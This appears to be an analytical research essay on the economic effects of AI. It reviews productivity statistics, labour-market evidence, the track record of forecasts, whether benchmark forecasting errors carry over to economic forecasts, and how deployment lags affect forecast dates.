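Economists at the Federal Reserve disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects of AI on total productivity so far and attribute the recent pickup mostly to things that happened before generative AI spread. The timing supports this explanation, since the post-2019 average includes nearly three years before ChatGPT. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects.

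Other measures are weaker than the headline figures. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of productivity that removes the effect of running people and machines harder when demand is strong. It grew only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, according to *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026).

According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculated that labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 didn't come from TFP, and that TFP was falling in 2026. If he is right, workers produced more mainly because they had more equipment. 冯 also reports that Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI has probably added about half a percentage point in total since 2019.

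Productivity growth has been 0.7 percentage points above its old average for nearly seven years, leaving productivity almost 5% higher than it would otherwise have been. By Furman's estimate, AI would account for about a tenth of that gain.

### Why a small effect doesn't show

Even perfectly measured productivity growth would vary from year to year because of recessions, energy prices and other factors. Suppose that without AI it varied around a known average with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a round number chosen for simplicity. The standard error of average growth over n years would then be 1/√n points. If AI added e points to annual growth, the effect would have an even chance of being statistically significant at the usual 95% level after about (1.96/e)² years.

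If AI raises annual productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points, as Goldman Sachs predicts, the effect would be detectable in national statistics in less than two years. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points would take about eight years to detect, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take nearly 800. We therefore couldn't use these statistics to tell Acemoglu's forecast from no effect at all in our lifetimes.

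Measuring AI's effect on productivity is harder still in practice, because nobody knows what growth would have been without AI. Growth since 2019 has been 0.7 points a year above the 2007 to 2019 average, about as much extra growth as Aghion and Bunel predicted from AI. But if other causes had already raised the trend to 2.2% by the time ChatGPT came out, there is no extra growth to explain. A large effect would be visible against either baseline, so the statistics are already good evidence that AI hasn't begun to transform the US economy, though they can't reliably distinguish a contribution of zero from one of half a point.

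### From tasks to output

Studies of single firms avoid much of this noise, and they show how gains on a task can shrink before they reach the customer. Suppose that coding is a third of the work behind each new version of a program, and that AI makes it three times as fast. Coding now takes a ninth of the original total time and the rest still takes two thirds, so the team can release 29% more versions in the same period, although a study that measured only coding would find a threefold gain.

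*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company before and after it introduced an AI mandate. AI came to write about 90% of the company's pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

The company coped by having people review a smaller share of the changes. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of changes had also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

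AI-written changes were about 56% longer than the others and took 22% longer from start to finish, though the company accepted them just as often. The equal acceptance rate is some evidence of their quality, but weaker evidence after the company began letting AI approve some changes. The number of pull requests also isn't a measure of output, because a tripling might mean three times as many useful features or the same features with far more small adjustments.

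Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity far more than software releases. As the example above illustrates, such a gap would appear if testing, reviewing and deciding what to build had become the bottleneck. It could also mean that programmers are producing code that nobody needs.

The effect of AI is even harder to find in measures less directly tied to coding, such as profit. In McKinsey's survey, the share of firms reporting that AI had affected their profit stayed flat. AI could still have affected output, because competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers. The survey question was also yes-or-no, so the answers can't show whether the effect grew at firms that already had one.

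Executives may be overestimating how much AI raises their firms' productivity. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at typical US firms, found that many firms use AI but few use it deeply. The productivity gains that executives perceived were larger than the measured ones. Developers in METR's first trial also overestimated AI's benefit, thinking it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

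However, the same survey suggests a weakness in the low forecasts. Acemoglu's formula counts only lower costs, but the gains in the survey seemed to come mostly from innovation and higher demand. If this is generally true, the formula misses much of what AI is already doing for firms.

Furman divides firms into three groups. Most don't yet use AI at scale. Some are less productive for now because they employ people to work out how to use it. Perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot. If those firms became, as a made-up example, 10% more productive and nothing changed elsewhere, total productivity would rise by about 1%. Losses in the second group could cancel much of that. So large gains at a few firms can be barely visible in national figures.

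### What has happened to jobs

Some predictions about jobs are extreme. *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Elon Musk believes machines will soon replace people in almost every occupation. The article's writer doubts that AI will bring a boom, but belongs to an Oxford research group that estimates up to half of British and American jobs are vulnerable to automation.

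Jobs that are "vulnerable" or "exposed" to AI won't necessarily disappear. Hatzius and colleagues estimated that AI could expose "the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs" worldwide to automation. They added up parts of jobs, so four people who could each hand a quarter of their work to AI count as one full-time job. They estimated that two thirds of US occupations were exposed to some degree, but expected AI to replace only 7% of US workers, most of whom would find new jobs.

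*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) includes a table showing that Acemoglu expected very little disruption to employment by 2030. So far the overall figures fit his expectation better than Musk's. The Tribune reports that US employers had 7.5 million vacancies in September 2026 and that layoffs had barely changed at 1.6 million. About 3.4 million people quit their jobs, more than in August, and workers don't usually quit if they expect trouble finding another job.

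The clearest evidence of harm concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. Carollo and colleagues also see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but describe the overall labour-market effects as small and mixed.

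A gap of this size might not be visible in national employment figures. If that group would normally make up 1.5% of all workers (another invented figure), a 19% shortfall would be less than 0.3% of employment, even if none of the missing workers found jobs elsewhere. Some probably did, and firms may have hired older people instead, so the gap can't be converted directly into a number of lost jobs. It does show that some young people's prospects have changed.

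AI may not be the only cause. Mihov thinks big technology companies that blame AI for layoffs are mostly correcting for having hired too many people during and after the pandemic. The overall labour market had also slowed. In February 2026, Barr said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that job creation had been near zero over the previous year, but so had labour force growth. Beginners suffer most when firms stop hiring, whatever the reason. But a general slowdown wouldn't explain why they did worse in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

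In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of workers' chatbot use to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in the AI-exposed occupations they studied. This is good evidence about early chatbots, but the data predate the wide use of coding agents, so it is much weaker evidence about the tools firms use now.

People also cite the fall in labour's share of US output as a sign of automation. The share reached 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Acemoglu predicted that AI would widen the gap between income from capital and income from labour. But the fall alone doesn't show that AI caused it, because pay can lag behind output for many other reasons.

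### Which forecasts have failed

Few of the forecasts have reached their dates.

| Forecast | Due | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton (2016): no need to train more radiologists | 2021 to 2026 | Failed |
| Altman (2025): agents may materially change companies' output | 2025 | No clear sign in national output |
| Goldman Sachs (2023): AI adds 0.1 points to US growth | 2027 | Not due |
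| Musk: US growth above 4% | 2027 | Not due |
| Korinek and colleagues (2026): TFP gain of 0.7% to 13.4% | 2030 | Not due |
| Acemoglu (2024): TFP gain of at most 0.66% | 2034 | Not due |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024): TFP gain of 6.8% | 2034 | Not due |

Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth for ten years, starting once about half of businesses had adopted it. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share was still under a fifth at the end of 2025, so it is too early to call the prediction a failure, as people sometimes do. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US Global Long Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reports that the bank's forecasts for specific years were much lower, with AI adding 0.1 points to US growth in 2027 and 0.4 in 2034. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* explains that the bank's ordinary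 forecasts already assume some technological progress, so adding the full 1.5 points would count some of that progress twice.

We can check only roughly whether the ten-year forecasts are on course. Expressed as labour productivity, Acemoglu's forecast is 0.12 points a year, the bottom of Haskel and Corrado's range. That adds up to about 0.3 points from the start of 2024 to mid-2026, while Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year adds up to 1.7. Furman's estimate of half a point is a little above the first total and well below the second. This comparison relies on one economist's judgement and assumes that gains arrive evenly. If they instead speed up as more firms adopt AI, Acemoglu's forecast will turn out too low even though little has happened yet.

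Musk's forecast will be the easiest to grade, because he predicts more than twice the 2% growth that Goldman Sachs predicted for the same year. Even growth above 4% would not prove that AI had made people more productive, because spending on building data centres also counts towards GDP. Furman thinks that AI still affects the US economy mainly through this kind of spending.

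## Do errors on benchmark questions predict errors on economic questions?

The sixth step of the argument depends on error transfer, the extent to which a forecaster's errors on one kind of question carry over to another. People who believe that errors transfer may mean any of three things. The first is that a crowd that underpredicts benchmark scores will also underpredict AI's economic effects. The second is that the individuals who forecast benchmarks best also forecast the economy best, so we should adopt their views. The third is that people base their economic forecasts on their views of what AI will be able to do, so correcting those views would also correct the forecasts.

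Any of these can be true without the others. If everyone in a crowd guessed exactly half the right answer to every question, the crowd would err in the same direction every time, but everyone would be equally accurate.

### Do crowds err in the same direction?

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, with 111 questions and prize money. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023. For each question, he found the outcome's percentile in the crowd's combined forecast at the time the question closed. He reversed the scale for questions where lower numbers meant faster progress, so that higher percentiles always meant faster progress. If the crowd was unbiased, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100.

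Across all 69 questions, Prieto couldn't distinguish the percentiles from an even spread, but errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. The crowd underpredicted benchmark scores and overpredicted both computing power and the number of research papers. It also overpredicted economic indicators, but so slightly that chance could explain it.

The evidence is stronger that the crowd's errors on benchmark questions differed from its errors on economic questions. Prieto compared the benchmark questions with each of the other groups and found gaps so large that chance alone would produce them less than 1% of the time. So the crowd's errors on benchmarks didn't carry over to the economic questions.

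However, those economic questions had little to do with AI's effect on the economy. They were about things like the market value of certain technology companies and the weight of information technology in the S&P 500. Share prices can fall because interest rates rise, even while AI is improving quickly.

There were also few questions of each kind. If the 69 were divided equally among the four groups, each would have about 17. Over 17 independent questions, an unbiased crowd's average percentile would usually fall between 36 and 64, so forecasts could be fairly biased and still be "consistent with no bias". Forecasts about several technology companies' share prices aren't independent, which widens the range.

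Prieto doubts that some of the other questions measured AI progress. Several concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest lack the chips that AI developers use. The number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on the timing of conference deadlines. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT's release, when AI companies had much less revenue to forecast.

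The 2025 AI Digest survey is more relevant because it included a question about AI companies' sales. Its 421 respondents were mostly fairly new to AI work, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
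| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Revenue was almost twice the forecast, while most of the benchmark forecasts were close. Part of the revenue error arose because AI Digest gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion.

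The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4 from the figure that respondents saw. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so we estimate that the starting figure accounts for roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from faster growth than respondents expected, by a factor of 4.8. Epoch thinks the starting figure mattered a little less, because many respondents who explained their forecasts projected growth of two to three times a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion from the correct figure.

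Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, which would be lower for a growing company. This probably wasn't common, because of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, which is about right, but on revenue only 58% did. The 58% is weak evidence of overconfidence, because all the respondents were forecasting the same number, and one surprising year made many of them wrong together.

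These respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost any other group but still underpredicted revenue, so their error can't have come from underestimating benchmark progress in general. They also overpredicted how worried the public would be, some of them because they expected AI to disrupt the job market. Anyone who inferred from the revenue error that AI was affecting society sooner than expected would have been wrong about public opinion.

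Including two forecasts from earlier sections, the record looks like this:

| Forecasts | Benchmarks | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament, to 2023 | Too low | Technology shares slightly too high, perhaps by chance |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Far too low | Climate technology too high |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | Mostly close | Revenue far too low, public concern too high |
| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | Mostly too high | Revenue slightly too low |

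These four exercises give no support for adjusting an economic forecast by the amount that a benchmark forecast missed. If benchmark errors predicted economic errors, the two columns would match. They come closest for AI Digest's revenue question, where the benchmark error was small and the revenue error was large but in the same direction. Four exercises can't rule out a connection, especially since climate technology and share prices are poor stand-ins for AI's economic effects.

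### Are the same people accurate on both?

Even if crowds have no consistent bias, some people could have better judgement than others on all kinds of questions. We can look for this in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants forecast both events in the next few years and the chance of catastrophes by 2100, including human extinction.

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' views of long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of each risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

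With 169 people, a correlation of about 0.15 would usually be statistically significant, so a strong relation would probably have shown up. But luck in the accuracy scores makes any real correlation look weaker. If luck caused three quarters of the variation in scores, for example, the measured correlation would be half the true one. The tournament also asked many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, and these hardly separate good forecasters from bad ones.

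Only four of the 38 questions were about AI test results, and risk by 2100 isn't an economic outcome. The result shows that picking the most accurate short-run forecasters wouldn't change one's view of long-run risk much. It doesn't show that people who are good at short-run forecasts are bad at long-run ones, because nobody knows yet which estimates of the risk by 2100 are right.

The AI Digest survey allows a comparison more relevant to the argument about transformative AI. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts, so they should have scored better if the results had supported those forecasts. Epoch AI found that they scored slightly worse, averaging −0.014 compared with 0.059 for those who expected it later. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so chance could easily explain such a small difference.

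This comparison would have been harder to interpret in a year when scores far exceeded the median forecast. People who always guess high would have done well that year, and many of them would also expect transformative AI soon. Their early dates would then have looked like the views of skilled forecasters, even if they had done well only because they guess high. In 2025 the median benchmark forecasts were mostly close, so guessing high brought little advantage.

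The 2022 tournament shows the risk of trusting forecasters because their high guesses turned out to be right. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI tests and climate technology, which made them more accurate on the first but less accurate on the second. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, since each expert was counted on questions in their own field. One possible explanation is that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the technology does well.

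The superforecasters are a better test because they answered both sets of questions. They were too pessimistic about AI tests but too optimistic about climate technology, so correcting for their pessimism about AI would have made their climate forecasts worse. The climate questions were about costs and deployment, and in that respect they are closer than test-score questions to questions about AI's economic effects. But AI deployment may go very differently from carbon removal, because AI companies can provide their product through existing computers, while carbon-removal companies have to build large machines.

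### Do views on capability determine views on growth?

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects combine a judgement about what AI will be able to do with a judgement about how its use will affect the economy. An error in a benchmark forecast is evidence about the first judgement. How much that error should change the combined forecast depends on how much the forecast relies on each judgement.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people for the two judgements separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who worked at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

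Respondents first forecast US economic outcomes, taking everything into account. They then made the same forecasts on the assumption that AI had reached each of three levels by the end of 2030, and gave the probability of each level. The descriptions are long, but in brief:

- **Slow:** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
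- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI is better than any freelance programmer and can do years of research in months or less, while robots can work in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, even if firms aren't using it yet. The table shows the economists' average probabilities and median growth forecasts.

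| Scenario | Probability | Annual growth, 2025–2029 | Annual growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| All things considered | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how much an error about capability would change the growth forecast. Suppose the economists realised they had been too pessimistic about AI and doubled the probability of the rapid scenario to 28%, taking the extra 14 points from the slow one. Growth is 1.3 points higher in the rapid scenario, so expected growth to 2029 would rise by 14% of 1.3, or about 0.2 points. Even if they became certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise only to 3.3%, well short of the 5% threshold for transformative AI.

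The AI experts expected faster growth in the rapid scenario, with medians of 3.7% in the 2020s and 5.3% in the late 2040s. About 23% of the economists and 36% of the AI experts forecast growth of at least 5% by 2030 in that scenario. A surprise about capability would change these forecasters' growth expectations much more.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters of AI's economic effects disagree much more about AI than about economics. If that were right, benchmark results could settle much of the dispute. Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim by dividing up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread.

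Their method randomly draws a scenario using the economists' probabilities, then an economist, and then an outcome from the range that this economist considers possible in that scenario. The results vary for four reasons, and a standard statistical formula divides the total variance among them.

| Source of variance in growth forecasts | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 | AI experts, 2045–2049 |
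|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mostly about the effects of capable AI. The economists' disagreement about growth within a scenario was about 50 times as large as their disagreement about which scenario would occur.

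Variance is measured in squared units, which exaggerates the contrast. The second kind of disagreement depends on how much growth differs between scenarios and on how much people differ about the probabilities:

(m₁ − m₀)² × Var(p)

Here m₁ is the average growth forecast in the rapid scenario, m₀ is the average in the other two, and p is a person's probability of rapid progress. For growth to 2029, the published shares imply that m₁ − m₀ was about one percentage point and that p had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Disagreement about capability therefore moved growth forecasts by around 0.08 percentage points, while disagreement about its effects moved them by around 0.6. The ratio is still large, at about seven to one.

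A simpler comparison gives a similar result. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability expected growth of 2.6% to 2029, while the rest expected 2.2%. Views on capability and growth were therefore somewhat connected, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped a great deal.

Another survey suggests that economists' views on AI capability can change without changing their growth forecasts. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing expert panel a shorter version of the questions. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice as high as in the main survey, but made the same 2.5% forecast for growth to 2029. For the late 2040s, the panel's economists forecast 3.0%, compared with 2.5% in the main survey. The two surveys asked different people, so we can't tell how much of either difference came from their views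 on AI.

### Did the scenarios hide disagreement about AI?

The result depends on the scenarios capturing what people disagree about. There are several reasons to think that they capture only part of it.

One problem is that the forecast periods don't match the date of the scenarios. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers the five years to the beginning of 2030. AI that becomes very capable in late 2030 can affect growth in that period only through earlier versions of the technology and investment in anticipation of it, so we would expect the choice of scenario to make little difference to the forecast. The forecast for the late 2040s covers a period long after the scenarios. Two economists can agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about the next fifteen years of AI progress, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics.

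The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, although economists disagreed most about the probability of the slow one. A quarter of them gave it 17% or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. This probably doesn't change the conclusion for growth to 2029, because growth in the two scenarios differs by only 0.6 percentage points. Moving 43 points of probability from one scenario to the other changes the forecast by less than 0.3 points, and most pairs of economists were less than 43 points apart.

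Two respondents might also read the same description of the rapid scenario and picture different things, one imagining AI that barely meets its requirements and the other imagining AI far beyond them. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had a limited effect. Respondents whose explanations departed from the scenarios mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

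When the institute used nearly identical scenarios in an earlier survey of its expert panel, critics raised a more basic objection, that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress. Besides the software jobs and the household robots, that scenario includes AI that can book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent and produce a song as good as a major record label's. Respondents had no scenario in which AI stays much as it was in 2025. One critic thought the slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence.

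A researcher on that survey replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. The researcher added that some respondents had complained of the opposite, that AI could already do what the slow scenario described. Choosing the best match gives pessimists an option, but it also hides more disagreement about AI progress, because someone who expects AI to stall and someone who expects steady improvement can both choose "slow". If they then forecast different growth rates, the calculation counts the difference as a disagreement about economics.

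Calling such a demanding scenario "slow" may also have made much faster progress seem likely. And before respondents gave their probabilities, Karger and colleagues told them the average answers of an earlier group of experts, which may have drawn their answers together. The effect can't have been very strong, given how much economists still disagreed about the slow scenario.

Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have kept their growth forecasts too close to past growth, because the survey page prominently displayed a graph of it. Their sample may also lack people with the most extreme views of AI. Someone who expects AI to automate research and cause explosive economic growth might disagree with these economists mainly about AI's capabilities, as Cunningham argued, even if the economists disagree with one another mainly about its economic effects.

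Together, these problems mean that the true share of disagreement about AI is larger than 0.3%, perhaps much larger for the 2040s. But they don't undermine the finding that most of these economists expected only modest extra growth even when told to assume very capable AI. The reason they gave most often was slow and uneven adoption, and benchmark results can't show whether they are right about that. The economists could be badly wrong about the effects of AI, but that would be a separate error from underpredicting benchmark results.

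### Questions that will test this

To test directly whether errors on capability questions carry over to economic questions, researchers need forecasts of both from the same people, and then the actual outcomes. The institute's standing panel will make this possible. Its members have forecast scores on programming problems and METR's time horizon, and in February 2026 they also forecast GDP growth, labour-force participation and the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households. By early 2030, researchers will be able to check whether those who underpredicted the benchmarks also underpredicted the economic changes.

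The survey by Karger and colleagues will allow them to separate two errors that usually come mixed together. Once we know which scenario occurred, the total error in a growth forecast is:

actual − forecast = (actual − forecast for that scenario) + (forecast for that scenario − forecast)

The last bracket is the part of the error that comes from misjudging AI's capabilities. Suppose rapid progress occurs and growth to 2029 is 4%. The median economist, who forecast 2.5%, will have been 1.5 points too low, with 0.8 points coming from not expecting rapid progress and 0.7 from underestimating its effects. If rapid progress occurs but growth is 2.5%, the forecast will look perfect, because the 0.8-point error from not expecting rapid progress will be cancelled by an equal overestimate of its effects.

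Growth also depends on recessions and other things unrelated to AI, so some of the survey's narrower questions may be more useful. Economists expected generative AI to assist with 10.1% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 3.4% in 2024, or 24.2% in the rapid scenario. They expected AI's share of US electricity use to rise from about 1% to 4.0%, or to 7.4% in the rapid scenario. Both forecasts vary far more between scenarios than the growth forecasts do, which makes errors about capability easier to detect.

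The 2022 tournament also has questions that resolve in 2030. They cover labour-force participation, software's share of the economy, US spending on computer research, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance that he will at 1%, and experts put it at 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-run risk.

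A few results will come sooner, because Karger and colleagues asked about US growth and productivity over the year to the fourth quarter of 2026, and about the top AI company's annual recurring revenue at the end of 2026. The answers will show whether forecasters are still underpredicting revenue while predicting growth correctly. None of them can show much about a crowd's general bias, though, because each question has only one answer, which is the same for everyone who forecast it.

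## Does a deployment lag cancel faster capability growth or only delay its effects?

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey who pointed to slow adoption were predicting a long deployment lag, which is the time between when an AI system can do a kind of work and when it does much of that work in the economy. Whether a long lag is a reason to ignore benchmark surprises, as people often assume, depends on whether the lag grows, shrinks or stays the same when capable AI arrives early.

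### One surprise, four possible dates

Suppose a forecaster expects transformative AI in 20 years, then learns that AI is gaining capabilities in 60% of the time they had allowed. The table shows four ways to revise the date. All numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Original forecast | After the surprise | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | 12 years to capable AI, plus 8 to deploy it | 7.2 + 8 | 15.2 years |
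| Separate bottleneck | The later of capability (10) and complements (12), plus 8 | The later of 6 and 12, plus 8 | 20 years |
| Shrinking lag | 12 + 8 | 7.2 + 5 | 12.2 years |
| Whole forecast scaled | 20 | 60% of 20 | 12 years |

"Complements" are things that AI needs before it can be useful, such as electric power or a regulator's permission.

A fixed lag delays the effects of capable AI but doesn't change how many years early they arrive. If AI becomes capable 4.8 years earlier than predicted, the transformation also comes 4.8 years earlier. Those 4.8 years are a smaller share of the total forecast with the lag (24%) than without it (40%). Even with a 30-year lag, the forecast would fall from 42 years to 37.2.

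The gain disappears entirely only in the second case, where capability wasn't the bottleneck. A bottleneck can also remove just part of the gain. If the complements took 8 years instead of 12, the original date would be 18 years away. Reaching the capability in 6 years would then bring that date forward to 16 years away, so two of the four years gained would be lost.

The lag is fixed if firms take as long to absorb each new generation of AI as they took with the last, and it is shrinking if each new capability spreads faster than the one before. If there is a separate bottleneck, we would see capable systems go unused for lack of power or permits, then a jump in use once these arrived. To justify scaling the whole forecast, we would need evidence that faster AI progress speeds up everything else in proportion, including construction and legislation, which is a demanding condition.

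### How long earlier technologies took

The standard example of a long lag is the electrification of factories. The light bulb dates from 1879, but by the turn of the century only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT* takes these figures from the economist Paul David. David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) used this history to explain why computers had by then done little to raise measured productivity. American manufacturing productivity surged only after the First World War, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

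Part of the delay came because factories had been laid out for steam power, with machines clustered around a central power shaft. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that replacing steam with electric power brought almost no measurable gain by itself. The gain came when each machine got its own small motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, owners could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them.

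Forty years probably overestimates the deployment lag, though. Light bulbs couldn't power factory machines, and engineers spent part of that time developing motors and power networks that could. That part counts as development time (the 12 in the table), and only the rest counts as deployment lag (the 8).

Electrification is also one hand-picked technology. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lags were shorter for newer technologies. The average includes many poor countries, so it overstates the wait in the countries where AI companies sell most. But it measures the time until a technology first arrives in a country, and wide use can take much longer.

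A third argument for long lags is that a new general-purpose technology needs a lot of investment, such as retraining staff and redesigning how they work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official statistics mostly miss this investment. Suppose a firm of 100 people moves 10 of them from production to redesigning the business around AI. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics don't count the redesign as output. Later the 10 return and everyone produces 15% more than before. Measured output goes from 90 to 115, so measured productivity rises by 28%, although the true gain is 15%. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

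Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that total factor productivity in the United States in 2017 would have been about 16% higher than the official figure if the statistics had counted such investments in computer hardware and software.

If AI is following a J-curve, today's weak productivity figures are compatible with large gains later. But a technology that never raises productivity also begins with spending and no visible return, so weak figures alone can't show that gains are coming.

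### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for a long deployment lag is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow, even if its capabilities keep advancing quickly. Their central claim is that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

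They separate invention (new methods and capabilities) from innovation (products that use them) and diffusion (people and organisations taking them up). Diffusion starts with early adoption by individuals and continues with a later adaptation that may require new laws or organisations. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates invention with language models, innovation with an AI code editor built on them, and early adoption with individuals using the editor to make simple apps.

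Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give air traffic control as an example of the limit on the last stage. It still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. They also repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while the real bottlenecks are things like regulation.

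Much of their evidence is about the difference between having a technology and using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

The first example also shows that a lag can end quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Users didn't need years to adapt, because the obstacle had been having to pick a model from a menu. A doctor's caution about diagnosis is harder to remove, since malpractice law and professional codes support it.

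Narayanan and Kapoor write that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. This is right about their framework, because a breakthrough in capability is no evidence about diffusion. But if the lag is fixed, an early breakthrough would bring the transformation forward even if their account of diffusion is entirely correct. The date would stay the same only if something other than capability were holding the transformation back.

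They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, so it is hard to tell which case they have in mind. They expected 2027 to look much like 2025, and think that detailed scenarios beyond that are useful only to people who share the assumptions behind *AI 2027*. They point out that Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, published predictions in 2021 that were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. This supports their view that the two are separate questions, though it is one person's record.

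### Could AI spread faster?

Firms can get AI models faster than factories could get motors, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because learning and reorganising take as long as ever. A factory owner in 1900 had to pay for motors and often a new building, whereas a firm with computers can start using an AI model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that getting access is now almost instantaneous. They contrast this with the 1990s, when people waited for computers to get cheaper and had usually tried the internet elsewhere before paying for it at home.

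Coding agents have spread much faster than robotaxis, which suggests the effect is sometimes more than slight, at least where workers can adopt a tool without anyone else's agreement.

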